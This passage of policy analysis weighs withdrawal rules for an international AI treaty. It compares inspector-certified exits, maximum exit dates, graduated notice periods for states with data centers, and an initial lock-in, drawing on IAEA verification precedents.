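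A treaty could keep a withdrawing state bound until inspectors certified that it had met certain conditions, such as giving up its large chip clusters as MIRI's draft requires, instead of releasing it on a fixed date. This would remove the state's incentive to delay until the notice period ran out. But it would also let the inspectors, and anyone who could influence them, keep the state in the treaty indefinitely.

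Disputes could drag on even if everyone acted honestly. The IAEA spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran before its board found a breach. A government facing a similar wait would probably stop complying rather than wait. One compromise would set a latest exit date, perhaps 18 or 24 months after the notice, and allow an earlier exit if inspectors certified that the conditions had been met. A state that cooperated with inspectors could then leave sooner than one that obstructed them.

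**A shorter period when an outsider catches up.** If inspectors must confirm the outsider's progress before the shorter period applies, the time they take reduces the longest notice a party could accept. If O were seven months and confirmation took one month, a party that had a finished data center but still needed three months of training could accept at most three months' notice. If confirmation took three months, it could accept only one.

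Confirmation might take even longer, because the treaty's inspectors would have no right to enter a country that had never joined. They would have to rely on satellite images, trade records and intelligence from the parties, and some of those parties might want a quick exit for other reasons.

An AI treaty could require longer notice from states that could resume faster. The IAEA's detection goals suggest this approach, since they give inspectors less time when the material is closer to a weapon. In the calculation, a state that kept a capable model and a working data center would have to give 11.5 months' notice for the others to have 12 months of warning. A state that had neither a data center nor permission to build one until it left would have to give only five months' notice, if it then needed three months to train.

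This rule would reward governments for giving up equipment, because they could leave sooner. It would also give the longest notice periods to the United States and China, whose agreement the treaty would need most. They might accept that if the rule treated them alike, but any difference between their data centers could lead to a dispute over which had to wait longer.

An initial lock-in period would keep every party in the treaty while inspectors counted the chips and built up their monitoring. A sudden exit could be most dangerous in those first years, because developers would still have their staff, code and recent models. The lock-in would also give companies time to plan around the limits without guessing whether the treaty would survive the year.

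The main drawback of a lock-in is that a party could not respond to an outsider by leaving. If the United States and China had both joined, this would matter least in the first couple of years, before Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up. After that the lock-in would become riskier, and the treaty would need either an exception or a way to raise the limit for everyone.
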